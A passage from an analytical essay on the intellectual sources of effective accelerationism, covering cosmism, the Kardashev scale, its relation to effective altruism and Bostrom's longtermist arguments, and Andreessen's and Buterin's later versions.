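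By March 2023 people were mixing the different meanings. In the Space that diyhpl.us transcribed, Andreessen offered to "channel my inner Nick Land", after warning that he was no expert. He said Land would regard the economic take-off of the past few centuries as "the beginning of the intelligence explosion". On this account, a modern company was already a crude AI, and people had been building AI "the hard way" for 300 years. Andreessen used Good's phrase to describe Land's theory. His summary is fair to Land's view of capital, but it leaves out Good's mechanism, in which a machine redesigns itself.

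In the same discussion, Beff doubted that one machine would become far more capable than the others. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which he took to mean that no single model can be best at everything, and predicted that companies would train many specialised models on their own data. But the theorem concerns average performance over every possible problem, including countless ones with no pattern to find, and real-world problems are a much narrower set. People outperform mice at almost every intellectual task, and the theorem does not rule out a machine outperforming people in the same way. Beff's point about data is stronger, since a laboratory that has used up the public internet may need data that other firms hold.

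Kurzweil's hope that humans will merge with machines appears in e/acc mainly in Verdon's later remarks. Torres quotes Verdon as "bullish" about finding money for human-machine augmentation, which Verdon called the "transhumanist path forward".

### Pinches of cosmism

Verdon's only known comment on cosmism is that "e/acc adds pinches of cosmism to the basic accelerationist framework". Torres quotes it in the December 2023 Truthdig essay as evidence that e/acc belongs with the TESCREAL ideologies, but does not say when or where Verdon said it. A founder's description of his own ideas is normally good evidence, but without a date this one cannot show what Verdon had in mind in 2022. The July notes never mention cosmism. Verdon also describes cosmism as only a small addition to accelerationism.

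Verdon might have meant either of two things by the word. One is Russian cosmism, which began with Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian. He taught that humanity had one "common task", to defeat death through science and then resurrect everyone who had ever died. He believed the living owed this to their parents, who had owed it to theirs, and that people would have to settle other worlds because the Earth could not hold them all. Fedorov's followers published most of his work after his death, and scholars began to speak of "Russian cosmism" only in the later twentieth century.

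Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) studied as a teenager in the library where Fedorov worked. He became a provincial schoolteacher and in 1903 published the equation that relates a rocket's speed to the fuel it burns. He believed that even atoms have a faint capacity to feel, and he concluded that advanced beings should fill the universe with happy, perfected life and painlessly replace the primitive kinds that suffer.

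The modern version comes largely from Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who helped popularise the term "AGI". In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), he took the name from the Russians but not their system, and proposed joy, growth and choice as his basic values. The book includes ten "Cosmist Convictions", written mostly by Giulio Prisco. They predict mind uploading, sentient AI, travel to the stars and the engineering of space and time through "scientific 'future magic'", the phrase Torres uses to describe cosmism.

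Like Fedorov, Goertzel and Prisco expected science to resurrect the dead, in their case by copying them into the future. In both forms of cosmism, intelligence should also steer the universe, but the reasons differ. Fedorov saw this work as a religious duty that everyone owed to the dead, and he distrusted commerce as a distraction from it. Goertzel appealed to what individuals would enjoy and choose. Brennan calls cosmism "a near-synonym to extropianism", which is reasonable for Goertzel's version but not for Fedorov's.

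E/acc has little in common with Fedorov beyond the wish to leave Earth. Fedorov objected to the ordinary idea of progress because it meant sons prided themselves on surpassing their fathers. Beff asks humanity to accept that its successors will surpass it, and compares anyone who resists to a species afraid of its own evolution. He also trusts competition, whereas Fedorov wanted a common project. Tsiolkovsky is closer to e/acc because he too was willing to see higher forms of life replace lower ones, though his aim was to end suffering.

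The modern cosmists are a more likely source. On Turing Church, Prisco endorsed Beff's "will of the universe" and agreed that people would eventually need new physical substrates to become "cosmic engineers". He helped write the Convictions, so he is well placed to recognise their themes. He still wanted humans to settle the solar system this century "to keep the spirit alive and strong", which the July notes do not require. But in his single remark, Verdon names neither Goertzel nor any Russian.

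### The Kardashev scale

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed his scale in 1964 to help astronomers decide what kind of radio signals an alien civilisation might send. He sorted civilisations by power, meaning the energy they use each second. Type I used about 4 × 10¹² watts, roughly what humanity used at the time. Type II used the output of a star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III that of a galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷. He calculated that, with energy use growing 1% a year, humanity would reach Type II in about 3,200 years and Type III in 5,800.

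Later writers moved Type I up to mean a civilisation that uses all the energy available on its planet. The astronomer Carl Sagan turned the types into a continuous scale in 1973:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is power in watts. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the logarithm of that is 13.3. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives K = 0.73. Type I falls at 10¹⁶ watts, Type II at 10²⁶ and Type III at 10³⁶.

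Because K is logarithmic, the remaining distance to Type I looks short. Doubling the world's energy use would add only 0.03 to K, and reaching Type I would require 500 times as much energy as people use today. At 2% growth a year, energy use would take a little over 300 years to reach that level.

Heat would become a problem before then. Generating 10¹⁶ watts on Earth from nuclear fusion would release waste heat equal to about 8% of the sunlight the planet absorbs. That alone would warm the surface by roughly 5°C. Solar panels would add less heat, because much of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. Beff therefore has a sound physical reason for looking to space.

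Verdon describes accelerating effectively as "climbing the Kardashev gradient", in a phrase Torres quotes. The Kardashev scale, like cosmism, is missing from the July notes, although it suits their talk of capturing energy on ever larger scales. By December 2023 it had its own chapter in Verdon's interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, just before the one on e/acc. Opponents of e/acc use the scale too. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord proposed adding a Type IV for a civilisation that controls 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, which comes to 4.06 on Sagan's formula.

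Kardashev needed a quantity that an astronomer could detect from far away, and he did not claim that civilisations with a higher rating were better. The scale measures how much energy a civilisation consumes, not what it gains from it. If a city replaced its 60-watt bulbs with equally bright 10-watt ones, its people would lose nothing, but the rating would fall. A war that doubled fuel consumption would raise it. The anthropologist Leslie White had avoided part of this problem in 1943, when he proposed that culture advances with the energy each person commands or with the efficiency of the tools that use it. Kardashev's types account for neither efficiency nor population.

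They also don't measure whether anyone is there to benefit. A star surrounded by machines that feel nothing would rank as high as one surrounded by flourishing societies. Swarthy's stated goal was to preserve consciousness, so by his own standard e/acc would need a different measure.

Verdon's defence seems to be that energy use shows the direction of progress but is not the goal. He explained "effective" as finding the actions that most help "the expansion of the scope and scale of civilization", and energy is an obvious indicator of scale. Every hospital, school and computer needs some. Countries that use very little are poor, and people often use what they save through efficiency to do more. In the March 2023 Space, Beff linked energy to value by saying that technocapital rewards whoever creates lasting utility. If that is right, a growing civilisation will mostly burn energy on things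 people want.

This argument is fair for a poor country, where a second light bulb or a refrigerator changes a family's life, but weaker for a rich one, where extra energy adds much less to health or life expectancy. Markets also respond only to people who can pay, which excludes future generations.

In machine learning, an algorithm that follows a "gradient" by always taking the steepest way up can stop on a small hill and miss the mountain beside it. A civilisation that always chose the fastest increase in energy use could make the same mistake, for instance by burning cheap coal for a century while neglecting the research it needed to reach the stars.

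## Is e/acc a reply to effective altruism or a branch of it?

E/acc started as a reply to effective altruism. Its founders took the word "effective" from that movement's name to make fun of it, and bayeslord has said he feared what effective altruists might do with their money and influence. But the two movements agree on a surprising amount about the far future. A 2003 paper by Bostrom contains perhaps the best argument for e/acc's position, along with the answer most longtermists give to it.

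### How effective altruism grew

MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) traces effective altruism to applied ethics, philanthropy and speculative technology. The ethics came largely from Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that people in rich countries who decline to help the distant poor are like someone who lets a child drown to keep their clothes clean. Toby Ord read Singer as a student at Oxford in 2005. He then found a survey of public-health programmes in which the best were about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. At that ratio, $50,000 spent on the best does ten times as much good as $50 million spent on the worst. In 2009 Ord and another Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill, started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities.

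In New York, two former hedge-fund employees had founded GiveWell in 2007 to work out which charities achieve the most per dollar. The Rationalists were gathering online at about the same time. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson began writing for the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and LessWrong followed in 2009. Bostrom had set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, so the city was soon home to both people who worried about human extinction and people who compared malaria charities.

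The founders of e/acc parodied the name "effective altruism", which came from a vote in 2011. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a new group that advised people on careers, needed a name for the charity that would run them both. Seventeen people voted, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won. The new name replaced "super-hardcore do-gooder", the members' joking term for someone who tried to do as much good as possible.

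Over the next decade many effective altruists moved from global poverty to longtermism, where results are much harder to check. GiveWell calculated that the $187 million it directed to malaria nets and medicine in 2021 saved more than 36,000 lives, at about $5,200 each. Nobody can produce a similar figure for research on AI safety, but longtermists fund it anyway because they think so much is at stake. "There are trillions of people who have not yet been born," the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried told an interviewer in 2022. By then Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna mainly funded, had spent $260 million on the risks of advanced AI.

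Bankman-Fried had founded his exchange, FTX, to give the profits away. In February 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund, which had made 262 grants and investments by June. When swarthy named e/acc at the end of May, effective altruism had great wealth and growing political influence, although the fortunes of Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried had already begun to shrink. MacAskill's book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, came out in August. Effective altruism's worst scandal came in November, when FTX went bankrupt. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

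### Mockery and alarm

In the July notes, Beff objected only to the "anti-AGI factions of EA". By March 2023 the founders were attacking the whole outlook. In the Space that diyhpl.us transcribed, bayeslord called EA a form of "protestant guilt", in which people feel that their existence wrongs others and that they must make up for it. "I don't want to live that way," he said. Andreessen compared it to what Nietzsche called slave morality. Beff said that Rationalists wanted to write a single program for civilisation and run it for ever.

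Bayeslord's alarm was more specific. He had taken Bostrom's 2019 paper seriously when it came out, and he thought COVID had made its proposals more realistic. Then he saw people like Bankman-Fried "building up some power" and pushing politics in a certain direction.

He gave no example, but Carrick Flynn was a good one. Flynn had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Bostrom thanks him in the 2019 paper for his help with the manuscript. Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon with $11 million in support from a political committee that Bankman-Fried had set up. He lost the primary on 17 May 2022, two weeks before e/acc had a name. So Bankman-Fried's money did back someone from Bostrom's circle, but Flynn campaigned on economic growth and preparing for pandemics, not on surveillance.

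Bayeslord told this story four months after FTX collapsed, when Bankman-Fried had become easy to blame. The July notes mention neither him nor Bostrom, but they do reject a "CCP-style panopticon", meaning surveillance like that of the Chinese Communist Party. The founders therefore feared surveillance before the scandal, though the notes don't show that this fear came from Bostrom.

### What Bostrom argued about surveillance

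In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have rediscovered it. Governments also could not have removed the ingredients from the world.

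His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
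- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the destructive few. That would be over 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, and if each could destroy a city, catching most of them would not be enough. Threats of punishment would not deter them. He concludes that only very effective preventive policing, together with strong global governance, would protect civilisation against black balls in general. To illustrate such policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious.

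Bayeslord, who warned his listeners that he was "super paraphrasing", said that Bostrom recommends "a global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government". He got the measures roughly right but turned a conditional argument into a recommendation. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, he says, that is "a considerable reason in favor" of surveillance and global governance, and the strength of that reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against, which include the danger that despots could make themselves impossible to remove.

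Still, bayeslord had reason to worry. Bostrom chose to discuss the drawbacks in only a few paragraphs. He also argues that governments may need to build the system before any black ball appears, since they might have only hours or days to respond once one does, and that some extra risk of totalitarianism "might be worth accepting". A reader who distrusts governments could understand every condition in the paper and still find it frightening.

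Bostrom also proposes a milder policy that bayeslord left out. Under "differential technological development", people would delay dangerous technologies and accelerate protective ones, for example by improving the monitoring of disease outbreaks before making DNA synthesis cheaper. He points out that this makes sense even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, because the order of arrival still matters. This directly answers the claim in swarthy's post that nobody can stop technology. E/acc's founding texts do not separate technologies to delay from technologies to accelerate.

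### A common picture of the future

In the July notes, Beff reasons in a similar way to effective altruists, though he never uses their favourite word, "impact". He calls work on moving minds into non-biological hardware "one of the best ways" to speed the growth of civilisation. A careers adviser at 80,000 Hours would disagree with his advice but recognise his method of picking a very large goal and ranking jobs by how much they contribute to it.

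Both movements also hope for a civilisation that spreads far beyond Earth, and many people in both think a mind could run on a computer. Both fear stagnation. MacAskill counts technological stagnation among the great threats to future generations, and Beff told the Space that the lack of progress in theoretical physics since the 1970s was "heartbreaking".

The phrase "the light of consciousness" is not specific to either movement. Swarthy took it from Elon Musk, who later called MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* "a close match for my philosophy". MacAskill worried that people were confusing his philosophy with Musk's worldview. The phrase suggests that swarthy and some longtermists admired similar ambitions, but not that he learned them from longtermists.

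Some critics thought effective altruists were too keen on technology. In 2021 Luke Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer circulated a paper, "Democratizing Risk", that criticized the field's "techno-utopian approach", by which they meant the assumption that developing technology as far as possible is bound to be good. A year later e/acc's founders accused some of the same effective altruists of having too little faith in technology.

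### The cost of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with stars "illuminating and heating empty rooms" while usable energy runs down across the universe. Beff's remark in the July notes that most free energy "lies outwards" has the same picture behind it. Bostrom then estimates how many lives humanity loses by not using that energy yet:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars.
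2. With very advanced technology, each star could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, so the supercluster could support 10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated people at a time.
4. If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives.

A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. He also gives a more cautious estimate for readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person. If 10 billion biological humans could live around an average star, more than 10 trillion lives would be lost for each second of delay.

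At this point the paper reads like an argument for e/acc. Bostrom even says that it seems to support "the greatest possible urgency of technological development". But he then considers the chance that humanity never reaches the stars at all. If civilisation survives with probability P, could flourish for T years and starts d years late, the value to expect is proportional to

P × (T − d)

Galaxies last for billions of years, so suppose T is 1 billion years and P is 90%. Raising P to 91% would then be worth a delay of about 11 million years, because 0.91 × 989 million is about 0.90 × 1 billion. This agrees with Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years" for one percentage point. Any delay people could realistically cause would last only years or decades. Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who counts all future lives should simply try to minimise existential risk, the risk of extinction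 or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

Effective altruists took up the paper's conclusion and largely forgot its first half. According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase typically mean the loss from failing to expand, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from expanding late. E/acc has in effect revived his concern about delay, though neither the July notes nor the discussion of Bostrom in the Space mentions the 2003 paper.

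### When would speed be right?

On the numbers above, a year's delay loses only a billionth of the future, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about one in a billion. By the same arithmetic, a delay that raises the risk by one in a billion is a mistake, so Bostrom's argument favours going slowly only if that is safer. An accelerationist could accept all his figures and still disagree with him about what makes people safe.

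Verdon's estimate that the danger from AGI is "zero or near zero" is not enough to rule out delaying it. If the danger were one in a million and a delay could remove it entirely, a delay of up to 1,000 years would still be worthwhile. Verdon must therefore also assume that delay would not reduce the danger or that it has dangers of its own.

Swarthy hinted at such dangers when he wrote that stalling progress "isn't risk free". Suppose that AI built today has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and that ten years of safety research would reduce this to 8%. Suppose also that AI, if it goes well, would end other threats such as engineered plagues. If those threats carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, waiting raises the chance of survival from 90% to about 91%. If they carry a 0.3% risk, waiting lowers it to about 89%. Waiting and building now are equally safe when the yearly risk is about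 0.22%. Nobody knows these numbers well enough to be sure whether waiting is safer, and the founding texts do not try to estimate them.

The answer also depends on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* Bostrom considers a "person-affecting" view, on which people have duties mainly to those who already exist or will exist anyway. On this view, it is no loss if trillions of possible people are never born. But if advanced technology might soon stop ageing, everyone who dies before then misses an enormous benefit. Bostrom says someone who holds this view would have to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe, and should put more emphasis on developing technology quickly. Ordinary economic discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits, has a similar effect.

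| Whose lives count | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Everyone's equally, over the next billion years | About 1 in a billion |
| Everyone's, discounted by 1% a year | About 1 in 100 |
| Only those of people alive now, if AI would end ageing | About 1 in 130 |

(The figures assume that survival is otherwise likely. The last one follows from about 60 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion.)

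An accelerationist can make a respectable case from the person-affecting view, and Yudkowsky made a version of it in 2000 when he counted the 150,000 people who die each day. But Beff can't easily make this case, because he wants more intelligence in the universe over the very long run, whoever has it. He therefore belongs with Bostrom in the first row of the table.

Beff differs from most longtermists over what would count as a catastrophe. Bostrom defines existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", and machines that people built would fit that description. If conscious machines replaced humanity and went on to flourish, Beff would see a success where most longtermists would see the worst possible failure. Let q be the chance that machines replace people, and w the value of their civilisation as a share of the value of a human one. The expected loss is then

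q × (1 − w)

If q is 10% and a machine civilisation would be worthless, the expected loss is 10% of the future's value. If the machine civilisation would be just as good as a human one, the loss is zero, and there is no reason to wait. But if it would be 90% as good, the loss is still 1%, which by Bostrom's arithmetic outweighs millions of years of delay. So Beff has to be almost certain that the successors would be at least as valuable as people. The July notes offer little support for this except his unargued claim that "zombie" minds would lose out to conscious ones.

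In an endnote to the 2019 paper that alarmed bayeslord, Bostrom also outlines a case for acceleration. He describes a "bleeding world hypothesis", on which the world is losing value so quickly that delay could be worse than the dangers of technology. This could be true because people are dying of old age, because better technology would prevent suffering, or because natural disasters might end civilisation before it reaches its potential.

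### How each side explains the quarrel

E/acc's founders see the dispute as one about control. In the Space, Beff said that slowing technology down and trying to control it were "the same goal", because officials find a uniform society easier to manage. He gave the example of COVID, when China chose one policy for the whole country while American states tried different ones and, in his view, found a good compromise sooner and did less damage to the economy.

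Bostrom's paper shows where effective altruists would object. If a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, he argues, even one state's failure to prevent it would be unacceptable. Experiments by individual states work well when a mistake mostly hurts the state that made it and other states can learn from it. The two sides disagree about whether this would be true of mistakes with advanced AI.

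Bayeslord had a different objection. He thought planners might control a complex system for a day or a week, but called it "laughable" to try over thousands or millions of years. This is a serious problem for longtermists who want to shape the distant future in detail, but less so for those trying to prevent extinction, because we can know that extinction is permanent without forecasting the distant future.

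Effective altruists do not see themselves as enemies of progress. Bostrom calls the overall effect of invention on humanity so far "overwhelmingly positive", and most longtermists would be happy to accelerate medicine or clean energy. They see the dispute as being about a few technologies that could kill everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk.

Journalists have tended to describe e/acc as a reaction to EA. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* calls it a "pro-AI backlash movement" provoked by EA's fears about AI, and says e/acc regards EA as the second coming of Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against industrial society. The backlash description fits the record well. The Kaczynski comparison is less exact, because a speaker in the March 2023 Space thought Kaczynski more honest than today's elites, who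 in his view want to control what industry has already produced rather than abolish industry.

### How far do shared premises show descent?

Torres treats the quarrel between e/acc and EA as a family dispute, a view that their shared premises make appealing. The name "effective accelerationism" proves that the founders had EA in mind, but similar wording is weak evidence that e/acc grew out of EA. People who set out to troll effective altruists would naturally borrow the word "effective" and talk of maximising something, whether or not EA had formed their views.

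E/acc and longtermism probably take their shared hopes for space and digital minds from an older source. *Astronomical Waste* cites Vinge, Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler, whose ideas had been circulating among transhumanists for years. Beff could have picked up the same ideas from any of them, or from science fiction. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropian mailing list, and Prisco wrote on Turing Church that he recognised the list's topics in e/acc. The two movements may therefore both have grown out of transhumanism, without one being a branch of the other.

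On present evidence, e/acc is a reply to effective altruism by people who already shared some of its hopes. To call it a branch, we would need evidence that a founder had once belonged to EA or had taken his views from it, and there is none in the July notes or the Space. Beff spoke of friends who had read too much LessWrong, and bayeslord had at least read Bostrom, so both knew their opponents' ideas, but there is no sign that they had ever held them. Swarthy is the most likely exception, because the concern for consciousness and extinction in his post is so close to longtermism and nobody knows what he had been reading. A LessWrong account or a Giving What We Can pledge in his name from before May 2022 would be better evidence that e/acc branched from EA than all the resemblances together.

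## Which ancestors did e/acc's later backers claim?

The investors who took up e/acc in 2023 adopted little of its original argument. Marc Andreessen, the most influential of them, argued for faster technological progress mainly on economic grounds. In October 2023 he listed Land and two of e/acc's founders among his inspirations, but he left out thermodynamics and promised that machines would keep serving people.

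### Stagnation before Land

Andreessen gave an early account of his views in the March 2023 Space, when Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, asked how he had come to accelerationism. In the transcript on diyhpl.us, Andreessen calls himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" and says that most accelerationists, left or right, want to speed things up to break them. He wanted faster change because he thought the main problem since the 1970s had been too little of it. Without growth, he said, politics becomes a fight over a fixed stock of wealth.

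The effects of slower growth compound. After 50 years, an economy growing 2% a year is 2.7 times its original size, while one growing 1% a year is only 1.6 times. When Andreessen asked whether his view counted as e/acc, Beff replied, "Nailed it." So Andreessen could join without believing that the universe favours dissipation or that minds will become non-biological.

His complaint closely resembles that of the economist Tyler Cowen, whose book *The Great Stagnation* came out in 2011. In 2019 Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a "science of progress", and a small movement formed around the idea.

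Andreessen turned to Land only later in the discussion. He said that in Land's theory the techno-capital machine has its own goals and "mankind has been enslaved to it". Masad, a newcomer to the movement, said that e/acc instead saw capitalism as a "thing that keeps giving". "It's actually good," Andreessen agreed, and Masad said that this was what "effective" meant in the movement's name. Beff, a founder of e/acc who was also present, had already given the same audience two other explanations, that the word was meant to mock effective altruism and that it was a call to contribute effectively.

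### What the manifesto kept

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argued that growth has three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He concluded that only technology can sustain growth, because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited. He called the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine" and credited the term to Land.

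Land's "Machinic Desire" and "Meltdown" use the phrase "technocapital singularity", but Beff and Masad had repeatedly said "techno-capital machine" in the Space. Land may have used the second phrase somewhere, but Andreessen could easily have picked it up from e/acc. Andreessen also urged readers to embrace "variance", as Beff had in the Space, and described the market as "a form of intelligence".

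But Andreessen reversed Land's view of whether people control technology. "It serves us," he wrote of the machine, adding that people will always be "the masters of technology". Seven months earlier he had correctly explained that Land thought the opposite, so he probably knew what he was changing, but he did not tell his readers about the disagreement.

The two men also disagree about work. Land expected employers to keep replacing people with machines. Andreessen claimed that in a free market, comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Comparative advantage is the economist David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading with others.

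Suppose a machine files documents twice as fast as a clerk but could earn $100 an hour designing engines. An hour of the clerk's filing frees half an hour of machine time, worth $50, so an employer has reason to hire the clerk. If machines become so plentiful that an extra hour costs only $1, the clerk's hour saves the employer 50 cents. The clerk can still find work, but perhaps not at a wage that pays for food. Ricardo's principle does not rule out what Land predicted. Andreessen's argument also requires that machine time stay scarce or that people remain better than machines at something buyers want.

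### What it left out

Andreessen left out entropy, the light of consciousness and the technocapital singularity, as well as swarthy's fear that technology could end all conscious life. He listed "existential risk" first among the names for what he called a six-decade "demoralization campaign". He also wrote that if people slow AI down, the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder".

Like the founders, Andreessen wanted to use far more energy, but he justified it as a way to improve human lives. He wanted to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then increase it 1,000-fold. If that level is American consumption per person, roughly three and a half times the world average, the total comes to about 7 × 10¹⁶ watts, seven times the modern threshold for Type I on the Kardashev scale. Andreessen recommended nuclear fission and fusion, but producing that much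 nuclear power on Earth would release heat equal to more than half the sunlight the planet absorbs. He saw "no inherent conflict" between the techno-capital machine and nature, but at this scale that would be true only if most of the energy were used in space.

His moral argument also differs from the founders'. He cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2% of the value their technology creates, and concluded that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. This answers effective altruists without appealing to the will of the universe. But the ratio covers only benefits and who receives them, so it does not show that a particular technology does more good than harm. Climate change is one of the harms it leaves out, and Nordhaus is best known for calculating the costs of that.

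### Fifty-six patron saints

The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints", whom Andreessen offered "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". Beff and bayeslord come first, ahead of Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith, because the list is in alphabetical order by first name and their Twitter handles begin with "@".

About a third of the saints are economists, far more than represent either ancestry usually claimed for e/acc:

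| Possible source | On the list | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| E/acc's founders | Beff Jezos, bayeslord | Swarthy, creatine_cycle |
| Accelerationist philosophy | Land | Deleuze, Guattari, Plant, Mark Fisher |
| Physics of dissipation | None | England, Prigogine |
| Transhumanism and the singularity | Kurzweil, von Neumann | More, FM-2030, Moravec, Vinge, Good |
| Effective altruism and Rationalism | None | MacAskill, Bostrom, Yudkowsky |
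| Economics | Smith, Ricardo, Hayek, Mises, Milton Friedman and others | Cowen |

Another saint is John Galt, the fictional inventor who leads a strike of the talented in Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Three more saints, Stewart Brand, Kevin Kelly and Louis Rossetto, helped create the optimistic Californian technology journalism of the *Whole Earth Catalog* and *Wired*.

The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, welcomed the "extropian enthusiasm" of Andreessen's manifesto. Andreessen had not traced this tone to any Extropian. He may have absorbed it from Kurzweil or *Wired*, or come to it independently.

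The list shows whom Andreessen wanted to be associated with in October 2023, but it doesn't show which ideas he took from whom, except where he quotes one of them in the text.

### Marinetti and Hayek

The Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who founded the Futurist movement in 1909, is the most controversial of Andreessen's saints besides Land. His first manifesto praised speed, machines and war, and in 1919 he helped write the programme of Mussolini's Fascists. Andreessen adapted Marinetti's line that poetry must be a violent assault on unknown forces, replacing "poetry" with "technology" and attributing the passage only to "a manifesto of a different time and place".

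An article in VICE attacked Andreessen for canonising "fascists and reactionaries". He borrowed from Marinetti without adopting his politics. Marinetti glorified war as a cleansing force, whereas Andreessen defended markets because they divert people who would otherwise "raise armies", and said he wanted liberal democracies to be strong. Andreessen mainly took the idea of the engineer as a conqueror, which suits an audience tired of apologising. Neither the July notes nor what survives of swarthy's post mentions Marinetti, so it was Andreessen who claimed Futurism as an ancestor, not the founders.

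Hayek is a more important source, since Andreessen relied on his argument against central planning. But *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (Farrell, 2023) pointed out that Hayek fiercely criticised the "religion of the engineers" in attacking the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French thinker who wanted scientists and industrialists to organise society. Farrell saw Andreessen's manifesto as a creed for a religion of progress and counted 113 uses of "we believe" in it.

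Andreessen defined accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He thereby gave the market a goal, as Beff had done, whereas Hayek valued markets because they serve people with different goals. Andreessen could still answer that he opposes planners as firmly as Hayek did.

### A reaction to the tech backlash

Nadia Asparouhova, a writer on technology culture, attributes e/acc's spread to technologists' loss of purpose rather than to any of these books. In her winter 2024 New Atlantis essay, she argues that this loss followed the 2016 US election, when politicians and journalists blamed their companies for misinformation and political division. Some became reformers. Others read Land and Yarvin, took up progress studies or became active in San Francisco's local politics. E/acc offered pride to people who felt condemned by the world and sometimes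 by their own colleagues. Beff told one audience that he wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes".

Her best evidence is the range of people who joined. Besides Andreessen and Garry Tan, she names Chris Prucha of the note-taking company Notion, Ciaran Lee of the customer-service company Intercom and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former US official. Many of the new supporters did not work on AI, so a quarrel over AI safety cannot fully explain their interest. She also describes Land's readers as a separate tribe with different complaints, which suggests that supporters could come to e/acc without going through him.

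The backlash explains the timing less well, since it was several years old by May 2022 and e/acc became popular only in 2023. Asparouhova adds two more recent causes. ChatGPT brought the safety debate to the public, and a fall in venture funding hurt morale. Her account probably works best if the backlash caused the resentment and ChatGPT gave people an occasion to express it. She is also sympathetic to the movement and offers examples rather than a survey of members.

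The journalist Max Read reached a similar conclusion with much less sympathy. Observational Epidemiology (2023), a blog, quotes him calling e/acc "less an ideology or philosophy than an affective organizer" for bored men with business degrees, meaning that it gave them a shared feeling. That could describe many people who added "e/acc" to their profiles, but the July notes do contain an argument, though a flawed one.

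If Asparouhova is right, Land, England and the Extropians matter less in explaining why e/acc succeeded, but they still matter as sources of its ideas.

### Buterin's d/acc

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen. He called his alternative "d/acc", in which the "d" could stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained. Buterin complained that both e/acc and its opponents had too many plans that gave a small group "extreme and opaque power".

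Buterin wanted people to accelerate technologies that make defence easier than attack. Better air filters, for example, protect a building against an engineered virus without giving its occupants a weapon. In a follow-up, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argued that free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expected a period of general conflict followed by rule by the strongest. He described people who want decentralisation but ignore defence as, in effect, decentralised e/accs.

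The label "d/acc" came from e/acc, but "differential" recalls Bostrom's proposal to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Buterin thus attached an accelerationist suffix to an idea from Bostrom, whose paper had alarmed bayeslord. As in 2017, anyone could put their own prefix before "/acc", and using the suffix no longer implied any debt to Land.

Buterin was also optimistic because later technology had often fixed problems that earlier technology caused, such as smog and acid rain. Critics replied that people solved those problems after years of visible damage, but might not get a second attempt with a superintelligent machine.

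### Land's San Francisco following

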